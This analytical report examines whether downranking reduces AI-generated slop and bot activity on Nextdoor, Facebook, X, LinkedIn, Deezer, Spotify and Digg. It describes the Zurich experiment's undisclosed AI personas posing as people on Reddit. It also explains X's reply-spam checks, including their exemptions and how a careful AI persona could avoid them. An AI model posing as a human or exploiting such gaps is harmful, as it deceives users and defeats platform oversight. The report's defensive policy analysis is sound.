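The finding that filtering doesn't reduce use of the platform applies less well to AI-generated content. About one in 1,750 posts that the control group saw in the 2023 trial was offensive, so hiding nearly all the offensive posts barely changed the feed. Pangram flagged 40% of LinkedIn's long posts as AI-generated, so hiding even half of those would give members a very different feed. Members might like it more or less, but the Nextdoor result gives little reason to expect their use of the platform to stay the same.

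People who post on Nextdoor also differ from slop producers in that they join with their real names and home addresses and write for their neighbours. Someone who runs fifty video channels for money has more reason to care about views and could respond quite differently to losing them.

### Hiding a comment and deleting it

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) comes closer to testing how authors respond. It analysed 412 million Facebook comments that US adults posted between June and August 2022. Cheng worked for Meta. A Facebook classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment unless a reader chose to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the author.

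Comments that score just above a threshold are almost the same as those that score just below it, but Facebook treats them differently. If the people who wrote them then behave differently, the treatment is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It does not require a randomised trial, but it measures the effect only for comments close to the threshold.

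Deletion reduced later violations by first-time offenders. Over the next seven days, they had about 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted, a drop of about half from the average of 0.23 among authors just below the threshold. The reduction was still there after 28 days, although by then the authors were commenting about as much as before. Deletion also reduced violations by other people in threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time.

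Hiding had no detectable effect on authors or threads. The estimate is precise for first-time offenders, about 723,000 of whom were near the hiding threshold. Its 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about 0.011 violations in the following week, a limit that is less than a tenth of the effect of deletion.

Grüning and Katsaros think the warning explains the difference, since people can't respond to a penalty they don't know about. This is plausible, but the Facebook study can't confirm it, because deletion both removes the comment and warns the commenter. The two groups of comments also differ, since those near the deletion threshold already looked more like violations. A cleaner test would hide comments in both groups and notify the commenters in only one.

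Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured a commenter's later violations by how often Facebook hid or deleted their comments. A commenter who learned to word threats so that Facebook's systems missed them would therefore appear to have improved.

The result on silent hiding is probably less discouraging for slop than it looks. Someone who posts a threat in an argument rarely checks how many people read it. A slop producer who earns money from views does check, and will notice if a video that would normally get 10,000 views gets 400 and earns little, even if they don't know why.

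### Facebook's penalties for repeat offenders

Facebook has also downranked groups and websites that repeatedly shared false stories, and it told group administrators when it did so, so the policy is a partial test of downranking with notice. An account that received two "false" ratings from fact-checkers within 90 days could lose distribution on everything it posted. In May 2021, Facebook extended the penalty from groups, Pages and websites to individual accounts (*Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation*).

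*Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* estimated the penalty's effect on engagement (the sum of likes, shares and comments) because its data didn't include views. Among groups whose administrators had publicly complained about the penalty notice, median engagement per post fell by 16% in the following 30 days. Among 138 other groups, identified from fact-checking records, it was 31% lower during penalty periods than at other times. For websites, engagement per article was 41% or 47% lower, depending on which fact-checking records the researchers used.

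These estimates have errors in both directions. The researchers had to guess when each penalty applied, which would make the effect look smaller. But each presumed penalty period began just after fact-checkers had rated two of a website's articles false, and one set of records included only articles with at least 100 shares. A site that has just had two widely shared articles may well do worse afterwards even without a penalty, which would make the effect look larger.

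The groups didn't clearly post less. Among 81 groups that had mentioned the notice, the median fell from 14.4 posts a day to 11.9, but the drop could be chance (p = 0.08). About 10% of their posts with links pointed to low-credibility sites before and after. These groups had chosen to complain in public, so they may have been more defiant than most.

The total engagement of the penalised groups didn't fall over 2021 either. Total Facebook engagement with the websites did fall from mid-2020, but so did sharing of the same sites on Twitter, which had no such arrangement with fact-checkers. A platform can therefore make each post less successful without shrinking the source's total audience. The penalty was also easy to undo, since an administrator could help restore the group's reach by deleting the offending post.

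The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) reported from an internal document that a ranking failure had stopped some of Facebook's demotions from working in late 2021. Views of posts from repeat misinformation offenders rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The increase faded and returned several times before engineers fixed the problem on 11 March 2022. The failure also affected the demotion of probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

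If the bug switched off the penalty in every feed, the penalty had been removing up to about 23% of those posts' views, because 100 is 23% less than 130. If it did so in only some feeds, the normal penalty was larger. Either way, the figure roughly fits the drops in engagement that the study of groups found and suggests that Facebook's demotions were fairly mild.

Meta disputed how much the failure mattered. A spokesperson told The Verge that it had caused "small, temporary increases to internal metrics", and TechHQ quoted the company as saying that the failure affected very few views because most posts aren't eligible for demotion. Meta's account and the reported 30% rise can both be true, since a 30% rise in a small category hardly changes the total. Facebook had introduced the fault in 2019, but it had no noticeable effect until October 2021, so even the company running a demotion can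 take a long time to see that it has failed.

Facebook's demotions were also too weak for posts with very high ranking scores. According to press reports on internal documents, which Nieman Lab summarised in 2021, a few posts had scores as high as a billion. Halving such a score still left the post at the top of the feed. One employee noted that the "civic demotions" weren't working.

Changing what the ranking score rewarded seems to have worked better. Facebook's data scientists reported that when the company stopped counting the "angry" reaction in its ranking, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. The equivalent for slop would be to stop rewarding the kinds of engagement it is best at getting, such as comments that the post itself asks for.

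### Rearranging people's feeds

Researchers can also change feeds without the platform's help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders or hides posts before they appear. Most of this work concerns hostile political posts.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested something very close to demotion in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*. For a week during the 2024 US election campaign, their browser extension moved hostile or antidemocratic political posts far down some participants' X feeds. Such posts had made up about a tenth of what participants saw. People could still reach them by scrolling, but few did, and exposure fell by 91% compared with the control group.

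Most participants in the experiment noticed no effect on how X worked for them. Their visits, time on X, and number of posts and replies didn't change significantly. They reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. That would be a large drop if real, but the trial had only 727 participants and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment shows that demotion can be very effective at reducing views, but it was too small to show whether demotion also reduces spread.

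Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, got a different result from Nextdoor's. For six weeks, their browser extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from some of 742 volunteers. The posts and comments these volunteers wrote became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. They also spent about 9% less time on Facebook and more on other sites.

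The amount of content hidden probably explains much of the difference. The extension hid 7% of everything the volunteers would have seen on the three platforms, while Nextdoor's filter hid a tiny fraction of 1% of posts. The extension study also measured the average toxicity of everything people wrote, which can pick up smaller changes than a count of clearly offensive posts. If the effect is real, people partly copy the tone of their feeds. They might copy AI-sounding posts in the same way, though this experiment didn't test that.

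The largest test, Kalra's (2025) *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, measured both views and shares on an Indian video app with about 200 million users. The app replaced the personalised feed of 2 million randomly chosen users with randomly selected posts, while a comparison group of 6 million kept the normal feed. Over a month, views of toxic posts about India's Muslim minority fell by 27%, but shares fell by only 20%. Users with the random feed were 18% more likely to share the toxic posts they saw.

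So spread fell by less than views. Users who liked toxic posts went looking for them, and many spent more time on other apps. In Kalra's model of user behaviour, a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts lowers sharing of them by only 0.16%. If that ratio held for bigger cuts, halving exposure would reduce sharing by only about 10%. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and a random feed is a much broader change than a penalty on one kind of post, since overall time on the app fell by 35%. Still, the estimate is a reason to doubt cascade calculations that assume reshares fall as much as views.

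The same could happen with slop. If a platform demotes AI-generated kitten videos, the people who see them least will probably be those who never cared for them, and the remaining viewers will be more eager than average to share them. The platform would then report a large fall in views, while the videos' main audience kept sharing them.

None of these experiments can show how producers respond to losing reach, because a creator with a million followers won't notice that a few of them have a modified browser. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own trial, which altered the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. It changed time on the platforms by less than half a minute a day in either direction. Stray and colleagues expect that if a platform reordered everyone's feed, changes in what creators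 make could matter more than the direct effect on viewers.

### LinkedIn and AI-generated posts

Before LinkedIn announced its rule against generic posts in May 2026, authors had a reason to use AI, because posts with more AI writing tended to get more engagement. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) ran 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026 through a detector that scores how heavily AI has written or edited a text, from 0 to 1. Among posts by the same author, each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with about 1.5% more reactions and comments.

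If that relationship holds over the whole scale, a fully AI-written post would get about 16% more engagement than the same author's unassisted posts. A penalty that cut engagement by about 14% would cancel the advantage. The author would still save time, though, and might prefer the AI post even if it did somewhat worse.

Most of the engagement advantage of AI-assisted posts seems to come from ordinary features. These posts were longer, had fewer links and more often asked readers to comment, share or follow. Ten such features statistically accounted for 92% of the association between AI assistance and engagement. Posts that asked for comments got about 60% more of them. LinkedIn could therefore remove much of the reward for AI posts without detecting AI, by giving less weight to length and to comments the author asked for, though this would also affect people who write long posts themselves.

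The evidence on posting frequency is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Authors whose AI use rose posted 10.7% more often in the second half of Wu and colleagues' study period, but those whose AI use fell also posted 4.5% more often. Authors whose use barely changed posted 5.7% less often. Something other than AI, such as a new job or a product launch, may have led people both to post more and to change how they wrote.

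LinkedIn provided the main figure since the rule came in. In August 2026, Srinivasan announced that members were seeing "40% less views on what we classify as AI slop" than a few weeks earlier, Stuff reported. He credited the new reporting button and changes to LinkedIn's detection systems.

This is weak evidence that downranking works, for several reasons:

- LinkedIn's own classifier decides what counts as slop, and the company was changing its detection systems at the time. When the button launched, Srinivasan said that slop is hard to define and that "the definition changes", according to Fortune (2026). If LinkedIn narrowed the definition, views of slop would fall without any change in the feed. If authors stopped using the phrases the classifier looks for, they would fall as well.
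- LinkedIn published no control group. Total views may have dropped over the same weeks, which fell in the middle of summer, and LinkedIn gave no figure for other posts.
- A few weeks is too short to show whether producers adapt or give up.
- Downranking wasn't the only measure. When LinkedIn announced the button, Srinivasan said that the company had blocked billions of automation attempts in the previous couple of months, including posting at scale, and would keep improving these defences, as TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button* (2026) reported. Nobody can view a post that LinkedIn has blocked.

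LinkedIn probably reduced the reach of some slop, since it had just acquired a lot of new data on what members dislike. It's hard to say by how much, and the company hasn't disclosed how reports affect reach, as TechCentral.ie points out. LinkedIn could answer most of these objections by running a holdout, applying the same version of the classifier to both periods, and publishing the result.

The 40% figure also doesn't measure how much content people produce. In May, LinkedIn's Lorenzetti told Entrepreneur that content creation was up and linked the timing to the rise of AI. Jacobs writes in *People have clicked the "Seems like AI slop" button on LinkedIn* that the company hasn't said whether the number of AI-generated posts is now falling.

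Research on AI labels adds a little evidence, mostly about how viewers react to a label. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies which found that engagement can fall when a post is labelled. But AI Forensics found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok in 2025, and no strong link between a post's label and its position in search results. If labels do put viewers off, a feed that learns from engagement will show labelled posts less often even without a separate penalty.

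### The results side by side

"Not measured" in the table means the source gives no usable figure for that outcome. Engagement replaces views where researchers had no view counts.

| Study | Penalty | Views | Spread | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nextdoor, 2022 (Grüning and Katsaros) | Hiding offensive comments after a report | Down 12% | Not measured | No detectable change |
| Nextdoor, 2023–24 (Grüning and Katsaros) | Hiding offensive content scored at creation | Posts down 95%, comments about 70% | Not measured | No detectable change |
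| Facebook comments, 2022 (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues) | Hiding without notice | Not measured | Not measured | No detectable change |
| Facebook comments, 2022 (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues) | Deletion with a warning | Not measured | Not measured | Violations down by about half in the next week |
| Facebook groups, 2021 (*Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*) | Demotion with notice to administrators | Engagement per post down 16–31% | Total engagement not clearly lower | 14.4 to 11.9 posts a day, possibly chance |
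| Facebook ranking failure, 2021–22 (The Verge) | Demotion stopped working | Up by as much as 30% | Not measured | Not measured |
| X, 2024 (Piccardi and colleagues) | Moving hostile political posts down the feed | Down 91% | Reshare rate lower, possibly chance | No significant change |
| Facebook, Twitter and YouTube (Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues) | Hiding toxic text | Average toxicity seen down 73% | Not measured | Viewers' own posts 25–30% less toxic |
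| Indian video app (Kalra) | Random feed | Toxic posts down 27% | Toxic shares down 20% | Not measured |
| LinkedIn, August 2026 (Rogelberg) | Reduced reach, alongside blocking | Down 40%, by LinkedIn's own count | Not measured | Not measured |

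## What happened when a music service stopped recommending AI tracks?

The music streaming service Deezer has kept fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations since 2025. According to its published figures, AI uploads rose about ninefold in a year and a half, while their share of listening stayed at 3% or less. Deezer credits its rule for the small share, but this is doubtful because Apple Music reports an equally small share and doesn't seem to have such a rule.

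### The rule and the detector

Deezer's software looks for artifacts, which are traces that song generators leave in the audio and that people usually can't hear. Each generator leaves different ones, so the software can also identify which model made a track. When it flags a track as fully AI-generated, Deezer drops the track from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer also keeps such tracks out of its charts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026). Listeners can still search for and play the track, so this is recommendation exclusion rather than removal.

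Since June 2025 Deezer has also put a visible AI tag on albums that contain at least one such track, but the exclusion applies only to the detected tracks.

According to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), the company's detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. If Deezer received 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human-made tracks in a day, the detector would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag at most nine human-made ones. Even if AI tracks made up only a tenth of uploads, about 999 in every 1,000 flags would be right. No platform has published comparable error rates for detecting AI-generated text.

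These are Deezer's own numbers, and it sells the detector to other companies. The rates probably depend on which AI generator made the track. Deezer can add a new generator to the detector once it has examples of its output. It also reports progress on catching generators the detector hasn't been trained on, but doesn't give a separate error rate for them. The detector doesn't usually tag tracks that people made with some help from AI, which Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters are harder to detect. The figures below therefore cover only music that the software recognises as wholly synthetic.

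### From 10,000 AI tracks a day to 90,000

The table combines figures from the April 2026 release and two Deezer publications, *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The column for other tracks is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Date | AI tracks a day | AI share of uploads | Other tracks a day | AI share of streams | Fraudulent share of AI streams |
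|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 | Not given | Not given |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 | 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 | 1–3% | Up to 85% (for 2025) |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | About 90,000 | 1–3% | Up to 85% (for 2025) |

Uploads of other music barely changed, so the AI tracks came on top of them and didn't replace them.

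AI tracks' share of streams rose too, from 0.5% to between 1% and 3%, while the exclusion was in force. Much of that rise was probably fraud. If 70% of AI streams were fraudulent in September 2025 and 85% were fraudulent later, real listening to AI tracks went from about 0.15% of all streams to between 0.15% and 0.45%, so it may have tripled or not grown at all. Both fraud figures are upper limits, and Deezer applied the 85% to 2025 as a whole, so the later range is rough.

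In October 2026, Deezer still reported nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day in a company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Uploads may have levelled off, but the sentence giving this figure is nearly identical to one in July's release, so it may repeat the old measurement.

In the same announcement, Deezer said it had detected and excluded over 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. It had counted 13.4 million in 2025, which leaves more than 28 million for the first eight months of 2026, or almost 118,000 a day. The 90,000 daily uploads that Deezer reports can't account for that. It may also have scanned older parts of its catalogue, or daily uploads may be higher than reported.

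### Did the exclusion keep listening low?

Deezer said in its July release that AI music gets so few streams because the company excludes it from recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer has no measurements from before the exclusion, because it began excluding AI tracks in the same year it began detecting them. It also hasn't published results from a holdout group.

Apple Music is the best available comparison. Its head, Oliver Schusser, said in an interview published in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI" and that they made up less than 0.5% of usage, AppleInsider reported. That usage share is about the same as Deezer's, excluding fraudulent streams.

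Apple doesn't seem to bar AI tracks from recommendations. In an open letter that May, it described labelling rules and anti-fraud measures and said it was not banning AI music, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*. *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026), a comparison of streaming services for the music industry site Hypebot, lists exclusion from recommendations for Deezer and Spotify but only distributor checks for Apple. In August Apple made its AI tags compulsory for suppliers and announced a "Made With AI" label for listeners, neither of which limits a track's reach.

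The comparison weakens Deezer's claim but doesn't refute it. Apple relies heavily on human editors, who may rarely choose AI tracks, so it could be getting a similar result without a formal rule. It could also be demoting AI tracks without saying so. The two services also have different listeners.

Much of the gap between AI tracks' share of uploads and their share of streams would exist under any policy, because new tracks compete with decades of older music. MusicRadar's *This change is about strengthening trust across the platform* puts Spotify's catalogue at around 100 million songs. Suppose music uploaded in the past year gets 10% of all streams (an invented figure). If 44% of those uploads were AI tracks and they were streamed as often as the other new tracks, they would get 4.4% of all streams.

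Under that assumption, real listening of 0.15–0.45% is still only 3–10% of what AI tracks would get on equal terms. Exclusion could explain part of the remaining gap. But the average for other new music includes albums by stars with millions of fans, while most AI tracks have no known artist. The fair comparison would be with songs that unknown musicians uploaded in the same week, which also tend to get few plays. Deezer says most AI uploads are never streamed, but gives no equivalent figure for human ones.

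Listeners' dislike of AI music could matter as well. The research company Luminate found that net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*. But people can only avoid AI music if they recognise it, and in Deezer's 2025 survey 97% of people couldn't tell two AI songs from a real one. Deezer's tags make AI music easier to recognise, so any effect of the tags is mixed up with the effect of excluding AI tracks from recommendations.

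Deezer has also looked at the music that new members bring from other services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. AI tracks could still be a tiny share of the music they saved. If one track in every thousand were synthetic, about 57% of people with 850 saved tracks would have at least one. The same figure for long-standing members would be a better test of Deezer's claim, and would support it if far fewer of them had saved AI tracks, allowing for the size of their libraries.

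The exclusion probably reduces listening to AI tracks, since recommendations help people find unfamiliar music. But Apple's figures and the size of the back catalogue suggest their share of listening would have been small anyway.

### Why uploads kept growing

Deezer believes most people who upload AI tracks do it to commit fraud. Services such as Spotify and Apple Music divide a pool of royalties in proportion to streams, and on Spotify a play counts once it reaches 30 seconds. A fraudster can therefore upload tracks and have bots play them to take money that would otherwise go to other artists.

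Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service pays €40 million a month for 10 billion streams, or 0.4 cents each. A fraudster runs 1,000 paid accounts at €12 a month, and each plays 500 tracks a day. That makes 15 million streams a month, which earn about €60,000 for €12,000 in subscriptions. Half a million daily plays of one song would be easy to spot, but if the fraudster spreads them over 10,000 generated songs, each gets only 50. Generators make this kind of fraud easier because they supply the songs almost for free.

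Excluding the songs from recommendations doesn't affect this business, because the automated accounts open them directly. Refusing to pay for fake plays can make it unprofitable. If the service catches 90% of the fake plays, the fraudster takes in about €6,000, which is less than the scheme costs to run. Deezer and Apple both withhold royalties for the fake streams they detect. Apple also fines offenders, and in February 2026 it doubled its penalty for extreme cases. Schusser credits the penalty with reducing fraud by 60% over time, by Apple's own estimate.

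Most fraudulent streams on Deezer are not of AI tracks, though. In 2025, 8% of all streams were fraudulent. Even if AI tracks had made up 3% of streams that year, and 85% of those had been fraudulent, they would have accounted for less than a third of the fraud.

One likely reason uploads kept rising on Deezer, which neither recommends AI tracks nor pays for the fake plays it catches, is that uploaders don't aim at Deezer in particular. Distributors typically send the same file to many services, and adding one more costs the uploader little or nothing. The Ankler puts Spotify at 777 million monthly users and over 30% of the global streaming market. Deezer is far smaller, so losing all income from it would hardly change what an uploader earns. Apple's numbers fit this explanation. Apple reports that manipulation makes up less than 0.5% of activity on its service, yet more than a third of the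 tracks delivered to it are AI tracks.

Some uploaders aren't committing fraud. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, uses the song generator Suno to turn her words into R&B songs under the name Xania Monet, which has appeared on the Billboard charts. Other people presumably upload songs they generated for fun and never expected to earn much from, so losing recommendations gives them little reason to stop.

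The ninefold rise shows that one service's exclusion wasn't enough to stop the growth, though uploads might have grown even faster without it. Properly testing whether AI producers give up when they lose reach would probably require the biggest services to adopt the rule too.

### From exclusion to takedown

In April 2026 Deezer was still saying that removing AI tracks needed careful consideration, although it stopped offering high-resolution versions of them, according to TechRadar's *‘Every label in the world is delivering AI’*. In July it announced that it would remove AI tracks used for streaming fraud and those that nobody had streamed for at least six months.

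The first part targets the fraudster's supply of songs, but it raises costs only slightly if the fraudster can generate and upload replacements. The second part clears space in the catalogue but can't reduce listening, because the tracks have no listeners. A fraudster could get around it by having an automated account play every track once in a while.

A track that Deezer excludes from recommendations is more likely to go six months without a play, and Deezer then deletes it. A little-known musician can therefore have a song deleted because the detector wrongly flagged it. At Deezer's stated error rate and about 90,000 human-made tracks a day, the detector would wrongly flag at most about 3,300 tracks a year. Deezer's October totals cover exclusions but not deletions.

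Spotify has used both measures on a larger scale. In October 2026 it reported that it had kept more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks out of recommendations that year, and that it had removed over 75 million. Houghton says the removals happened in the last year, but EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) notes that Spotify gave no period for them. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* had already reported the 75 million figure in September 2025, so the figure is probably not a count of new removals.

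The removal total is not a count of AI tracks, although some headlines treat it as one. The spam filter that Spotify announced in 2025 targets mass uploads, duplicates with altered details and tracks that last just over 30 seconds, all of which people can produce without AI. The total also doesn't show how many of the removed tracks were uploaded again under new names.

In August 2026 Spotify said that from mid-September it would put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles whose public identity appears to be AI-generated. It would also leave their music out of editorial and algorithmic recommendations by default, except for listeners who follow such artists. The rule depends on the artist's identity, not on how the music was made. A musician who sings every note but performs behind a photorealistic AI face could therefore lose recommendations, while a real person who uploads fully generated songs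 under their own name wouldn't lose them under this rule. Deezer's rule would exclude the second artist's songs from recommendations but not the first's.

Spotify's rule offers a better test than Deezer's because the artists it covers already had streams before it started. Researchers could compare their plays before and after September with those of similar human artists. The badge and the exclusion started together, so the comparison would measure their combined effect. Spotify said it would start with profiles above a certain audience size. If it disclosed that threshold, researchers could use artists just below it as a second comparison group.

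## Does downranking work against bot accounts and autonomous agents?

Downranking can hide what a bot posts, but it does much less about a bot that votes, follows people or sends private messages. X has published the code it uses to demote suspected bots, but not how often it identifies bots correctly. No platform has published a test of what bot operators do after it demotes their accounts.

### What bots do besides posting

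A platform can limit a post's reach because it chooses whose feeds the post enters. Replies are harder to limit because someone who opens a popular post to read the replies may see a bot persona's reply there, however low the platform ranks the persona's own posts. The platform can rank the replies too, but if a post has only six, most readers will see all of them.

Downranking doesn't limit private messages, which reach their recipients without competing for a place in a feed. It also doesn't limit votes or follows, which have no audience of their own to reduce. If 300 bots upvote a story that an ordinary member posted, demoting everything the bots have written doesn't affect the story. The platform would have to stop counting their votes.

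Groups of accounts can also produce the engagement that ranking systems reward. According to Mick, X shows strangers some new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers, and chooses them by their early likes. A post is eligible for its first two hours or 200 views. Its first and 32nd likes each open another way for strangers to find it. An operator with 33 accounts could therefore write a post from one and like it with the other 32, if X counts those likes. Coordinated accounts had a much larger effect than this in the CoSimRec simulation.

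X has also tried to favour people who know each other. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reported that in July 2026 X began showing users' posts more often to people they follow who follow them back. Mick puts the weight of a predicted reply between two such people at 20, while an ordinary reply had a weight of 5 in August. Both measures put bots that nobody follows at a disadvantage, but they help a persona that has persuaded real people to follow it back.

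AI personas can be persuasive without reaching people through a ranked feed. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used several accounts to post more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum, without telling its members. Some comments were written as invented people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor. The researchers reported that no member had suggested that AI wrote the comments. Reddit banned the accounts after the forum's moderators made the experiment public. Demoting the accounts in Reddit's main feed would have achieved little, because people met the comments inside debates they had chosen to read.

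### How X demotes a suspicious reply

X's spam checks run in Grox, a service for classifying posts that X added to its public code in May 2026. Onyx Digital Intelligence traced the part that deals with coordinated reply spam through the version released on 13 August. It has four steps:

1. A filter decides whether to examine a new reply at all. It skips the reply if the author of the original post has fewer than 1,000 followers, if the thread is less than two levels deep, or if the replying account has a high internal reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and international bodies. It also skips replies from Grok, X's own chatbot, and from an account called Gork.
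2. A language model reads the thread. X numbers the posts, tells the model to refer to them only by number, and marks the original post as one it must never flag. The model returns the posts it suspects.
3. Three fixed checks can throw out the result. The system discards it if the newest reply is not among the suspects, if the original author had already replied to that account earlier in the thread, or if the model suspects only one post.
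4. If the result survives, X gives every flagged reply a ranking score of zero and normally adds a label that can limit its visibility further.

The fixed checks protect people from some of the model's mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly flags 2% of genuine replies, and a thread has ten of them. X would demote the newest only if the model flagged it and at least one of the other nine. If the errors were independent, that would happen about 0.3% of the time. But the errors won't be fully independent, because one model reads the whole thread at once. If it misreads a joke that several people are repeating, it may flag all their replies.

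The same checks make the system poorly suited to catching a careful AI persona. If the persona leaves a single reply in a thread and the model finds nothing else suspicious there, the system drops the case. If the original author answers the persona, X can't use the persona's later replies in that thread to start a finding against it. A reply from the author is good evidence that an account isn't sending crude spam, but language models are good at holding conversations. The system is better suited to catching several accounts that reply to the same post with obvious promotions.

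The exemptions affect readers differently depending on whose posts they read. X skips this check for authors with under 1,000 followers and logs the reason as "low blast radius", which makes sense if running the model on every reply would cost too much. A person with 400 followers whose posts attract bots therefore gets no protection from this check. The same file contains another spam filter for threads where neither participant has more than 15,000 followers, which may still give small accounts some protection.

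Because of the depth rule, the coordinated-spam check covers only replies to other replies. It skips direct replies to a post, which have only one post above them, although a bot would get the most attention there. A separate system may cover many of the direct replies that matter most. It uses a version of Grok to rate replies from 0 to 3 in threads where the original author or the account being replied to has more than 15,000 followers. A reply rated 0 gets the zero score and the label.

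Accounts with grey badges or high reputation scores are only partly exempt. The filter checks only the account that wrote the newest reply, so X can still demote an earlier reply by a government account if the model flags it in the same thread. The separate system for large accounts lacks this exemption at its filter stage. In both cases X withholds the label but still writes the zero. Exempting these accounts from the model is reasonable if few of them are bots, although it would also exempt a hacked government account.

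The exemption for Grok is more awkward. X's own AI agent posts replies on a large scale, but the check for coordinated spam skips it. An outside developer's agent gets no such exemption, however openly it identifies itself. People usually summon Grok by tagging it, so its replies are less intrusive than unsolicited ones. X could judge every agent's replies by whether a user asked for them.

All these thresholds come from one analyst's reading of the August code, and X may have changed them since. Mick, who reads each release separately, supports one part of the account, reporting that X's automatic labels for reply spam already skipped big accounts.

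Those labels cover fast replies, gibberish and what X calls "llm slop", which Mick describes as AI-written replies under big accounts. Since 24 November they have also not applied to a reply if the post it answers mentions the replier by name. This exemption and the one for answering someone who replied to you protect people having a conversation, but two bots replying to each other can also qualify.

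X's code counts how often the classifier finds spam, how often it finds none, how often the model's output is unusable, and how often X withholds a label because an account is exempt. These counts would help outsiders judge the system, but Onyx Digital Intelligence found no published figures for withheld labels. All four counts together would show how often X acts, but not how often it is right. To measure accuracy, X would need people to review a random sample of its decisions, including the replies it left alone.

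### What the platforms' own counts show

In May 2018, years before language models could write replies, Twitter began ranking replies by their authors' behaviour. Its signals included whether someone had opened several accounts at once or kept mentioning people who didn't follow them. It moved replies from suspicious accounts behind a button that readers had to press to see more. Twitter said that in early tests abuse reports from conversations fell by 8% and those from search by 4%.

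The result suggests that demoting replies can reduce the harm readers notice, but the effect was modest and the policy targeted trolls as well as bots. Readers also file abuse reports only when they recognise something as abuse, so they might never report a polite AI persona that promotes a product or a candidate.

LinkedIn's numbers are much larger, but they count blocked attempts, and most of those weren't comments. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article wrongly describes LinkedIn's billions of automation attempts as billions of comment attempts. Hundreds of thousands of comments a day would total at most about 60 million in two months, or 3% of two billion.

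LinkedIn's count also measures attempts rather than accounts, so one blocked program that retries a thousand times could add a thousand to it. LinkedIn hasn't published how many automated comments get through, so a rise in the count could reflect better detection, more automation, or more retries by blocked software.

Communities, X's feature for groups with a shared interest, had fewer than 0.4% of X's users but produced 80% of spam reports, according to Engadget. X closed the feature in April 2026, mainly because it had never caught on. Removing a place where bots gather is a blunter measure than downranking them, because it also takes the feature away from the people who used it.

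X still had a bot problem after it closed Communities. In July, the company spent 24 hours posting live updates on its campaign against chatbot spam. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) presents the updates as a look at how the spam evolves and how X counters it.

Web traffic figures are a poor substitute for counts of bots on social networks. Rogelberg cites data from Cloudflare, which carries a large amount of web traffic, showing that bots made 61.9% of search requests in August 2026. Many of these requests probably come from software that fetches pages to read them. A program that reads a thousand LinkedIn posts puts a load on LinkedIn's servers without adding anything to other members' feeds.

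### Digg

Digg, a site where users submit links and vote on them, is a clear recent example of bots overwhelming a social platform. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought the brand back in 2025 and opened a public test version on 14 January 2026. It closed on 14 March, according to TechSpot. Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* describes "sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts" that arrived within hours of the launch.

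Digg's main defence was to remove accounts. Chowdhry, in *Digg*, reports that the company banned tens of thousands of them, or hundreds a day, using both its own tools and outside vendors' software. It still couldn't restore trust in the votes, which was fatal to the site because votes decided what people saw. Demoting the bots' submissions would not have stopped them from voting. The nearest equivalent to downranking for a voter is to show the vote on the voter's own screen but leave it out of the total.

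Some spammers used Digg to raise their websites' search rankings rather than to reach its readers. Digg noticed posts by people in search engine optimisation pointing out that its links still carried weight with Google. Downranking would do little to stop these spammers, because a search engine can still find and count a link on a public page that no Digg user sees. Digg would have had to delete the pages or mark the links so that search engines ignored them.

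Bots may not have been the main reason Digg failed. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports that Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, also blamed its failure to find a place in the market alongside established platforms. Digg hasn't said what share of its votes were fake, and it's easier for a company to blame its closure on bots than on a lack of interest.

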